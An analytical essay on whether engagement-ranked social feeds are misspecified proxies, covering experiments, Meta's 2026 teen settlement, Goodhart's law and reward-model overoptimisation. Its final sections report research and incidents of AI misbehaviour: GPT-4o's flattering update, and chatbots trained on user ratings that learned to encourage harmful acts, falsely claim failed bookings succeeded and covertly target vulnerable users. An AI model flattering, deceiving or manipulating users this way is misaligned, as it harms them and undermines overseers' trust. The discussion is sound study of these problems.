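The experiments suggest that a company would do worse if it stopped ranking by engagement. In the 2020 election study, Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent about 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. These figures are averages over the three months, so the drop by the end was probably larger.

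Facebook had run a similar test in 2018. After ten days, time spent was down by 3% and still falling at a roughly steady rate, while the company's score for meaningful interactions was down by about 20%. At that rate, time spent would have been down by 20% after a little over two months, so the two tests are broadly consistent.

Neither experiment reported the effect on daily users, which matters more to the company. Tom Cunningham, whose model of clicks and retention appears earlier, writes that people with ranked feeds typically use a platform on 1% to 9% more days in the long run and spend at least 10% more time on it. He adds that such tests understate the benefit, because when one person stops commenting, her friends have less reason to come back, and a test on a small group captures little of this effect. If revenue moved in proportion to daily use, a 3% drop in use would have cost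 Meta about $6 billion in 2025.

The experiments show that ranking by engagement earns more than a chronological feed, but that is a low standard, and a better objective might have earned more still. Of the two, the 2018 test tells us more about engagement ranking itself, because Facebook demoted poor posts in both versions of the feed.

### Posts that disappoint and posts that offend

Whether a better objective would earn more depends on which posts drive people away. Facebook demotes links to sites stuffed with ads, copied posts, and headlines that withhold or exaggerate information. According to Cunningham, experiments confirmed in most cases that demoting them raised long-run retention. But showing fewer of the posts he calls sensitive, such as abuse and hate speech, often makes a platform lose users.

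This is the best reason to think that two of the readings are right, each about different posts. The engagement objective was misspecified for clickbait, and the company gained by correcting it. For abuse and hate speech, the objective shaped the feed in a way that helped retention but harmed the people targeted.

Sensitive content probably brings the company only a small benefit. Cunningham puts its effect on retention at typically 0.1% or less, which for Meta would be worth about $200 million a year. A 2023 experiment produced a much larger estimate. A browser extension hid the most toxic 7% of posts on Facebook, and people consumed 20% less content overall. Cunningham finds this result odd, partly because the drop was nearly three times as large as the share of posts hidden, and he suspects that differences in who stayed in the experiment explain some of it.

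By his account, platforms spend around 5% of their total costs on moderating content, even though removing posts tends to lose them users. They do this partly because some of their staff think it is right, and partly because sensitive posts cause trouble with advertisers, app stores, journalists and regulators. If advertisers leave because of hate speech, the price of ads may fall across the whole company, and an experiment that compares two groups of users won't detect the fall. So even where engagement and retention move together, neither fully measures what the company wants.

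When platforms asked users about sensitive posts, the answers were often more positive than staff had expected. This supports the view that users are getting what they chose, at least for posts that mainly affect the person who sees them, but it doesn't justify posts that abuse someone else.

### Whether behaviour reveals what users want

The claim that users got what they chose assumes that people's behaviour reveals their preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this assumption can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' happiness. The paper compares such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it, when the guest would have preferred the host to move the bowl out of reach.

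In their model, each person has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. She looks at items one at a time. After each one, there is a probability p that her impulsive side takes her straight to the next. Otherwise, her thoughtful side decides whether to stay. After each item, there is also a probability q that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her. Until then each is worth v on average, and doing something else would be worth 1 per item. It follows that

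average items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit per visit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The term 1/(1 − q) is the number of items she wanted to see, and p/(1 − p) is the number she sees after she has had enough. Her thoughtful side knows about her impulsive side and won't open the app if the net benefit would be negative. The table gives some results for v = 1.5.

| Feed | p | Items she wants | Items per visit | Net benefit |
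|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsive scrolling | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat gripping | 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Very gripping | 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more gripping | 0.9 | 10 | None, because she stays away | 0 |
| More worth seeing | 0 | 14 | 14 | 7 |

The very gripping feed and the one with more worth seeing both keep her for 14 items, so an A/B test that measures the length of visits gives them the same score, although the second is worth seven times as much to her. Engineers who make the feed steadily more gripping will see visits get longer until p passes about 0.83, when she quits and the company loses a user. Until then, most of the harm falls on her.

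The model also partly supports the companies' defenders. Its users don't keep using an app that makes them worse off on balance, because their thoughtful side would stop them. Even the very gripping feed leaves them slightly better off than no feed. But this result assumes that users correctly predict how much they will scroll, and a fourteen-year-old with a new phone may not.

People's behaviour is hard to interpret. Users want to be paid to give up Facebook, yet Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. People may overestimate how much they would miss an app, or they may want to stay only because their friends are there.

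In a 2023 audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues asked users about individual posts from both their ranked and their chronological feeds. Overall, users slightly preferred the posts that the ranking picked, but they didn't prefer the political posts it picked, which were angrier and more hostile to the other side.

The Stanford-led study of outrage on X, published in *PNAS* in 2026, compared posts with users' values instead. According to Stanford HAI, 715 users filled in a survey that scored them on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. The researchers scored the posts in each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds on the same values. The ranked "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a person's values than posts that matched them, since people often engage with things they disagree with.

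People may want to see posts that clash with their values, as when a trade unionist wants to know what employers are saying. The researchers also worry that ranking by stated values could produce a feed that only echoes people's tastes. The study doesn't measure well-being or revenue. Together with the Twitter audit, it suggests that users get roughly what they want from most of a ranked feed, and that this claim is weakest for politics and other subjects that provoke them.

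### Allegations, a verdict and a settlement

In 2026, courts began to hear evidence about harm to teenagers. They were considering whether the companies had broken the law, not whether the feed's objective was good for business.

In March a California state court jury in Los Angeles found that Meta and Google had negligently designed their products in ways that contributed to a girl's mental health problems. *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Rossini, 2026) reports damages of $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google. Meta is appealing. The verdict concerned one person, and the jury did not have to decide how much the design had earned either company. New Mexico separately won judgments totalling more than $900 million against Meta, which is also challenging them.

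The largest case, which a group of states brought in 2023, went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. The day before, the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026) accused Meta of knowing its product was dangerous to young users and lying about it. According to Rossini, the states alleged that Meta had designed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and like counts to exploit teenagers' vulnerabilities and maximise engagement. They also accused it of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. In effect, the states alleged that the objective worked as Meta intended and that it harmed others.

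Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that in the first week, jurors heard from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and from current and former staff, some of whom had studied how teenagers used tools meant to reduce problematic use. Such tools show how a company trades safety against engagement. A time limit that a teenager has to find and switch on will probably reduce viewing time only a little, while the same limit as a default could reduce it a lot. The jury never reached a verdict, because Meta and the states settled less than ten days after the trial began. Rossini points out that the public will now see only part of the internal evidence.

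Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability. On 26 August, the judge entered the agreement as a consent judgment, which a court can enforce, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The judgment requires Meta to change its apps for teenagers in the participating states, but it doesn't establish that the states were right.

The main changes are as follows:

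- Teenagers get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and only a parent can lift the limit. Messages and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count.
- The apps shut between midnight and 6am, except for messages and settings.
- Like counts are hidden unless a parent allows them.
- Teenagers can choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow, and Meta must regularly offer it to them.

None of these alters the objective of the ranked feed. Meta can still rank posts by predicted engagement for a teenager who keeps the default feed, until she reaches her two-hour limit. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes one critic who says the agreement relies too much on parents and leaves alone the default algorithms that keep children in the apps, and another who notes that infinite scroll remains.

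The agreement restricts time spent, one of the factors in revenue. In effect, the states left the proxy in place but limited how far Meta could pursue it with teenagers.

### What the settlement costs Meta

News reports give several totals, from $17 billion to more than $18 billion. PPC Land added up the amounts in the settlement's own exhibits:

| Payment | Total | When Meta must pay |
|---|---|---|
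| Guaranteed instalments to the states | $11.66 billion | In ten instalments |
| States' legal and investigation costs | $0.08 billion | Within 30 days |
| Separate complaints about sharing users' data | $0.46 billion | Guaranteed |
| Contingent instalments | $5.02 billion | Only if rivals accept similar terms |
| **Guaranteed total** | **$12.19 billion** | |
| **Maximum** | **$17.21 billion** | |

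Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). That probably explains most of the difference between the settlement's maximum and the higher totals in the press, including the Associated Press's $18.59 billion.

Each guaranteed instalment is $1.17 billion, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, the company took in that much every 40 hours. If the contingent payments also fell due, the yearly cost would rise to $1.67 billion, or about 0.8% of 2025 revenue. The first year costs more because the first two instalments are less than four months apart.

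If these payments were the only cost, the harm would not have cost Meta enough to make the objective a mistake for the company. The payments would exceed the benefit only if the disputed features had raised Meta's revenue by less than about 0.6%. Nobody outside the company knows how much those features earn, but ranked feeds as a whole seem to raise daily use by more than that.

The settlement leaves thousands of similar individual claims unresolved, along with the school districts' claims. If 2,000 of the individual claims each ended with the same award against Meta as in Los Angeles, the company would owe $8.4 billion, though many will presumably fail or settle for less.

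The limits on use could also cost Meta as much as the instalments. Suppose teenagers in the participating states bring in 2% of Meta's revenue and the limits cut their time on its apps by a quarter. Meta would lose about 0.5% of its revenue, or $1 billion a year.

The final bill also understates the risk Meta took. The states had argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. A 10% chance of paying $200 billion, for example, is an expected cost of $20 billion, even if the company later settles for less. The legal costs so far look affordable, but a company that had correctly foreseen the risk might still have chosen a different design.

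### Failures that companies notice

The record may also be mixed because companies fix the failures their customers notice and leave the rest. YouTube moved to watch time after viewers abandoned misleading videos, and ad platforms moved towards conversions because advertisers can see when clicks don't lead to sales. Companies get no such signal when a student watches until three in the morning.

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a failure that neither the user nor the company notices. In the model, a feed offers a user two items on each visit, and she takes the one she prefers or does something else. Popular items are worth about 1 to everyone, with some random variation. Niche items are worth a lot to a few users and have negative value for the rest.

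Suppose one person in ten values niche items at 9 and the others value them at −1. A feed that offers only popular items gets a click on about 84% of visits. If it offered niche items to someone who values them at 9, she would click almost every time. Her clicks would rise by less than a fifth, but the average value she gets from each visit would rise from about 1.9 to 9.7. A click records only that she preferred an item to the alternatives, not how much more she enjoyed it.

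A feed can identify the people who love niche items only by showing those items to everyone for a while, which reduces clicks. Besbes and colleagues calculate that when such people are rare, a feed that explores this way and plans far enough ahead loses 0.12% of its engagement and gives users 53.4% more value. A company that launches only changes that raise engagement would reject this feed. Users wouldn't complain, because they wouldn't know what they were missing. The model has no ads and assumes that nobody leaves the platform, so it doesn't show whether the company would also lose revenue.

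This explanation only partly fits the history of feeds. BuzzFeed and several political parties told Facebook in 2018 that its new ranking rewarded angry posts, but the company did not remove the extra weight on comments and shares for political posts until 2021. Cunningham offers two reasons for such delays. One is that judging quality is open-ended and hard to check, whereas predicting engagement is a well-defined technical problem. The other is that companies fear accusations of political bias. After critics attacked Facebook in 2016 for letting people judge which topics were trending, it shut down many projects that relied on human judgement.

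Companies have also acted on failures that their users tolerate, such as abuse that helps retention. In those cases the pressure usually came from advertisers, regulators or the companies' own staff. Perhaps, then, companies correct a failure when someone who can put pressure on them notices it and they have a way to fix it that they can measure and defend. Lawsuits can create that pressure over harm to teenagers, because they attach a financial cost to harm that the feed's own data doesn't record.

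The argument is also hard to test fairly. We know about the failures that somebody eventually noticed, and can't count those that nobody has.

### Evidence that would separate a bad objective from a harmful one

A long experiment would be the most direct test. A company would keep its current ranking for one large random group and use a different ranking for another, for example one that gives more weight to predicted survey answers. After two years it would compare revenue and user welfare between the two groups.

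| Revenue with the new ranking | User welfare with the new ranking | What this would show about the old objective |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | It was misspecified and also bad for users |
| Higher | Lower | It was misspecified but better for users |
| Lower | Higher | It served the company at users' expense |
| Lower | Lower | It was the better of the two for both |

A company comparing its old objective with an alternative would have to add the costs that the comparison misses, such as lawsuits and lost advertisers. It would also have to assign whole groups of friends to the same ranking, because people's feeds affect each other. If the old objective did better, the company would know only that it beat that one alternative.

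Rare harms would be especially hard to find. If a feed lowers the well-being of one person in a thousand by a full standard deviation, the average falls by only 0.001 standard deviations. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting that would take survey answers from about 16 million people in each group. Harm to people who don't use the app, such as the targets of a rumour, wouldn't appear in a survey of users.

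The reasons managers give for their decisions can also help show whether the companies got what they wanted. Zuckerberg may have been protecting a proxy to the company's detriment when he put Facebook's score for meaningful interactions ahead of a wider improvement to the feed. But the company dropped its "bad for the world" demotion because visits fell, and visits are much closer to its real goal. Internal documents could show which kind of decision was more common, and a full trial might have made more of them public.

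Meta's appeal to its rivals is some further evidence, though weak, that the old design was profitable. Meta has publicly urged YouTube and TikTok to join it, even though it will owe the contingent $5.02 billion and face tighter limits itself if those two and Snap accept similar limits and the larger rivals make comparable payments. Rossini suggests that Meta wants to avoid bearing the cost of the limits alone. It would have less reason to worry about that cost if it expected shorter sessions to raise its long-run revenue. But the appeal also makes Meta look responsible, and Meta may doubt that its rivals will ever agree.

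The settlement may provide a better test. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) doesn't list Florida among the participating states, so unless Meta applies the limits there too, researchers could compare teenagers in Florida with those in neighbouring Georgia. If Georgia's teenagers slept better and were also more likely to still be using Instagram at 25, the old design would have been a mistake for Meta as well as for them. If they slept better but were more likely to stop using Instagram, the old design would have served the company. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data, but Bansal and Hendrix quote Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute as saying that the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential.

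## General results on optimising a proxy

Outsiders can't run the two-year experiment that would show whether a feed's objective cost its owner money. But theorists can prove what happens, under certain assumptions, when someone maximises an incomplete proxy, and we can check how well a feed fits those assumptions. Researchers have also measured the effect directly in language models, where they can build the true objective and track it as the proxy rises.

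### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law takes its name from a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about British monetary policy. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it in 2018. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, summarise them, and each has a simple example in a feed:

- Regressional: the proxy differs from the goal by some error, so the items with the highest scores tend to have errors in their favour, as when a dull post tops the feed because its photo happened to catch people's eye.
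- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes, as when posts with a 4% click-through rate are better than those with 2%, but posts with 15% are nearly all hoaxes.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal, as when people with free evenings both click more and visit more (the cause of the surrogate paradox described earlier).
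- Adversarial: somebody with other aims manipulates the proxy, as when a gossip page blurs an actor's face because the feed rewards clicks.

The regressional form is the mildest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for it. If the goal and the error are independent and both follow a bell curve, then

expected goal = average goal + (proxy − average proxy) × Var(goal) / [Var(goal) + Var(error)]

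where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Suppose the error has three times the variance of the goal. A post that scores 4 points above average on clicks is then worth only 1 point above average to the company. The company gets a quarter of what the score seemed to promise, but a higher score is still better, so optimising harder can't make the feed worse. The covariance model of clicks, quality and retention has the same property whenever clicks and retention are positively correlated.

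This reassuring result depends on the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers errors with thicker tails, where huge errors are much more common than huge differences in true value. If the tails of the error are thick enough, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring items.

In a crude model, the value of posts follows a bell curve and clicks measure it exactly for 99 posts in 100. The other post is a hoax whose score is 10 standard deviations too high. If a feed shows the top tenth of posts by score, their average value is about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. If it shows only the top hundredth, almost all of them are hoaxes, whose average value is just the mean for all posts. Since a feed shows only a small share of its candidates, its value depends heavily on which posts get the very highest scores.

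*Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, describes the regressional form as the easiest to correct, because the designer can discount each score for its likely error. Discounting every score in a feed by the same fraction would leave the order of posts unchanged, so discounting helps only if the company knows which scores are least reliable, such as those of new posts with few views. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because the relationship between proxy and goal changes sharply outside the range where the designer has data. A company needs experiments to find causal failures, and hard-to-fake signals to resist adversarial ones.

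The mechanisms often work together. The gossip page manipulates clicks, which puts more bad posts among the most clicked, and a feed that ranks by clicks then shows them to everyone. Facebook found that people who saw more clickbait were less active two years later, which is consistent with this combination, but the test wasn't designed to separate the mechanisms. The remedy depends on the mechanism. A cap on how much a high click rate can add to a post's score would limit extremal failures, but publishers could still adapt their headlines to the cap.

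### When an incomplete proxy must do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, optimising a proxy will eventually make its designer worse off. They describe the state of the world by a list of attributes, all of which the designer values, and call the state's total value to the designer U. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and the software keeps raising the proxy as far as it can.

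If the software ever settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the software could take a little more from that attribute and raise the proxy further. This may be tolerable if the lowest level isn't very bad. The main theorem covers cases where it is, and its proof has a simple core:

1. Pick any level of value u, however low. Among all the possible states worth at least u, find the one with the highest proxy score.
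2. From that state, take a little of an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy score.
3. The new state must be worth less than u, because no state worth at least u has such a high score.
4. Software that keeps raising the proxy will therefore eventually reach states worth less than u.

Since u can be any number, the loss has no limit. The result holds for every method of optimisation and however many attributes the proxy includes, as long as it omits at least one.

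Step 1 requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact.) Diminishing returns are a typical reason for this to be true. Step 2 requires that some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

An example with invented numbers shows how value can rise and then fall. A feed has ten units of space to divide between appeal (a) and trust (t). The true value is √a + √t, but the software maximises only a.

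| Appeal (the proxy) | Trust | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises the true value, because the feed has too little appeal. As appeal rises from 5 to 10, the proxy doubles while the true value falls by 29%. The last unit of appeal lowers the true value by 0.84, more than the previous four combined, so a company that checked the true value only occasionally might get little warning.

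The loss in this example is bounded, unlike the theorem's, because trust can't fall below zero and so the value can't fall below 3.16. The loss would be unbounded if trust could turn into distrust, with each unit of distrust freeing another unit for appeal but reducing the value by one. With appeal at 110 and distrust at 100, the value would be √110 − 100, or about −89.5, and the software would continue to increase both appeal and distrust.

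### Whether feeds meet the conditions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a feed as an example. Its designer values ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. None of the four attributes can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy covers only the first two. Suppose those start at 2 each and the other two at 6.78 each, so that the total value, the sum of all four, is 17.6. An even balance would raise the total to 20, but maximising the proxy lowers it to 14.1.

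That designer wants a healthy community for its own sake. A company that cares only about revenue loses from neglecting well-being only if doing so lowers revenue, for instance because unhappy users leave. The illustration also measures ad revenue by watch time or clicks, so it leaves out the gap between clicks and revenue. To apply the theorem to that gap, we have to identify which contributors to long-run revenue the ranking score omits.

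| Condition | How well a feed fits |
|---|---|
| The proxy omits something the company values | Well. Most ranking scores omit long-run retention and advertisers' goodwill |
| Omitted attributes compete with the proxy for resources | Partly. Posts compete for space, but a good post can raise both clicks and trust |
| The software raises the proxy as far as possible | Partly. A feed can only choose from existing posts, though publishers supply more clickable ones |
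| The proxy never changes | Poorly. Companies revise their weights |
| An omitted attribute can fall low enough | Partly. A user who leaves brings in no revenue, but she can't leave twice |

Because of the last condition, the theorem can't show that a feed will ruin its owner. The company can lose all the revenue from its users and perhaps pay large legal bills, but both losses are limited. It is still plausible that a company that never changed an incomplete proxy could end up earning less than when it started. The theorem doesn't specify how long this would take, and a company might profit from the early gains for many years.

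Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The simpler one is to update the proxy regularly. At each review, the designer works out which attributes would add the most value per unit of resource and puts those in the proxy. In the ten-unit example, when a is 2, an extra unit of appeal is worth about twice as much as an extra unit of trust, so the software should maximise appeal. The two are worth the same when a reaches 5, and after that the software should maximise trust.

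Updating the proxy at each review reliably helps only if the software changes things slowly compared with the time between reviews, and reduces the attributes the proxy omits only when doing so improves the proxy. If the software can waste resources freely, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. YouTube updated its proxy in this way when it moved from clicks to watch time and then to surveys. Facebook also revised its score for meaningful interactions, but publishers adapted much faster than the company did.

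The other remedy is to limit the software's impact by making it leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Any rise in the proxy is then a real gain. Bing did something similar when it looked for changes that raised revenue without harming measures of engagement. But a company has to measure an attribute to hold it steady, and it may have left the attribute out because it was hard to measure. The restriction can also prevent useful changes. If trust stays at 8 and all ten units are in use, appeal can't rise, even though trading some trust for more appeal would help.

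The two remedies work better together than either does alone. At each review, the software trades only between the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value. Under the model's assumptions, this eventually reaches the best possible state. However, the designer needs to know every attribute's marginal value, and a company that knew this about its feed would have little need for a proxy.

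### Paying people for what is easy to measure

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem with human employees. A worker divides her effort between several tasks, and her employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for the measurable tasks makes her work harder at those but draws effort away from the rest. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer may do best to pay no bonus at all.

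Suppose an engineer is happy to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind which task she does. On a flat salary, she spends 20 hours on raising clicks and 20 on quality, as her manager asks. If value is the sum of the square roots of the hours spent on each task, as in the ten-unit example, she produces 8.94. With a bonus for clicks, she spends 45 hours on clicks and none on quality, and produces 6.71. She would have to work 80 hours on clicks to produce as much as she did on the flat salary.

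The result depends on the two tasks competing for her effort. If better posts were the easiest way to get clicks, a bonus for clicks would also improve quality. Real employees may care about quality for its own sake, which would weaken the effect but probably not remove it.

This applies fairly directly to feed teams whose bonuses depend on engagement and to creators whose income depends on views, but less well to the ranking software. An employee on a flat salary can still follow an instruction to look after quality, but a ranking system with no objective cannot order posts. The nearest equivalent to a weaker bonus is a smaller weight on clicks, which gives other signals more influence on the order.

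Holmström and Milgrom also argue for giving easy-to-measure tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A company could do this by paying its ads team for results and keeping its quality team on salary. But both teams' work affects the same feed, so somebody has to decide between them, and a manager who relies on the measured results will tend to favour the ads team.

### Measured curves of over-optimisation

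In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall. At the time, engineers usually trained chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Engineers then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model, a proxy for people's judgement.

Human comparisons are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and defined its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised against those, and checked what happened to the true score. In one method, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The true score followed the formula

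true score = d × (α − βd)

Here α is the initial rate of gain and β is how quickly the gain wears off. The distance d measures how far the selected answers are from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the formula gives the following results.

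| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The reward model's score for the chosen answer keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. For reinforcement learning, a similar formula with log d instead of d inside the brackets worked better.

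Larger reward models and more training data raised true scores and reduced over-optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues attributed the early shortfall to regressional error and the later fall mainly to extremal error. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model continues to reward length even after extra length stops helping. They didn't expect adversarial effects, because they thought the models of the time weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

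Some later methods train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. They measured the true score by how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answers.

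The point at which the curve turns down depends on how much information about the goal went into the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest divergence that the designer allows, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

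Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation does not raise the true score and may lower it. They tested this with M ranging from 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a large reward model. The highest true score grew with √(log M) much as predicted, though for the smallest models log M fitted about equally well. Extra data therefore helps only a little. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

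Feeds have far more data than this, but M is the number of judgements that reflect the goal itself, which excludes click records. The company's evidence about long-run revenue comes from a few long experiments. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out a similar gap, between the labels people give and what they want. Their curves therefore show what happens when a proxy copies the labels imperfectly, whereas the main problem with clicks is that the labels themselves are wrong.

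### ChatGPT's flattering update

The closest parallel to the feed story is OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

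OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company explained that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings were useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. Comments were also a sensible signal for Facebook to use, but it gave them too much weight.

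OpenAI also decided to launch the update in much the way a feed team might. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company's offline tests missed the problem. Some testers felt the model was slightly off, but users rated it well in A/B tests, and OpenAI went ahead. It later blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback. A person may enjoy being told that her business plan is brilliant and give the answer a thumbs-up before finding out whether it was useful, just as she may click on the blurred actor before finding out whether the post was worth seeing.

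But this failure was much easier to see than a feed's, because users could recognise the flattery in a single conversation and complain publicly, whereas someone who slowly tires of clickbait may never say why she left. ChatGPT also carried no ads at the time, so longer conversations didn't directly bring in more revenue. The episode was too short to show whether flattery would have gained or lost OpenAI subscribers, but it does show that the company wanted something other than high ratings, since it withdrew a version that had received them.

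### Experiments on training for user feedback

Before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had trained chatbots on users' ratings to see what would happen (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). A second language model played the users. In each round, the chatbot talked to these simulated users, received good or bad ratings, and was retrained on the results.

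Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users wanted support for taking drugs or stealing, the chatbot learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, because the user couldn't see the error and gave it a good rating.

In the first experiments, every user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for people seeking advice about drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore made only 2% of the users in those conversations responsive to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information, encouraged them, and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little or no change.

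Personalised feeds carry a similar risk, as in Moehring's simulation of Reddit, where only some users got more low-credibility news. In both cases, the average over all users can look fine while a minority does badly. A chatbot can go further than a feed because it writes a new answer for each person, while a feed has to find an existing post. People also tell a chatbot much more about their troubles in a few sentences than they reveal by scrolling.

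Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests. Using a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, and it stopped the lies about bookings. But the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking at all, for instance by casting doubt on the weather at their destination, which was harder to detect. Publishers respond similarly when a feed introduces a rule about headlines, by finding something the rule doesn't cover.

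Only one of the four settings comes close to user tampering, where a system changes people to earn more reward later. In that setting, the chatbot persuaded undecided users to try something harmful, and they rated the chatbot higher after enjoying the experience. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and the chatbot was not noticeably more harmful.

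The experiments used simulated users, so they show what training can produce from certain ratings, not how often real people give such ratings. The harm was to the simulated users' welfare. Because the experiments didn't include subscriptions or cancellations, we can't tell from them whether a company that trained a chatbot this way would make or lose money.

### Language models competing for an audience

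A feed also shapes the behaviour of the people who write for it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people each chose between two messages at a time. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred and, in a second version, also on the audience's reasons.

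The second version raised the popularity of Qwen's social media posts to 7.5 percentage points above an even split with the untrained model's. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, although its instructions were to stay truthful. In one case the trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing, while the source article reported at least 78.

El and Zou's summary reports this as 188.6% more disinformation, which is correct but sounds more dramatic than three extra posts in a hundred. It was the largest increase they found. Llama's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. With a second simulated audience, described by demographic facts such as age and income instead of life stories, disinformation on social media rose in only one of four cases.

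The results for sales and elections were more consistent. Both models made more misleading product claims and used more populist rhetoric with both audiences, though misleading claims remained rare. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original ones in 56% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou didn't run the same test for social media, so we don't know whether real users would have found Qwen's posts more engaging.

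The language models in this experiment play the role of the gossip page rather than the feed. They compete for a reward that an audience controls, as publishers do in Cunningham's headline model. As on a feed, false details can spread because they win attention, even if nobody asked for falsehood. But Cunningham's readers learn to distrust exciting headlines, whereas El and Zou's audience judges each pair of messages without checking the facts or remembering who misled it before. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication. Their experiment gives some evidence that competing for approval can harm the public, but it can't show whether a publisher that made things up would eventually lose its readers.
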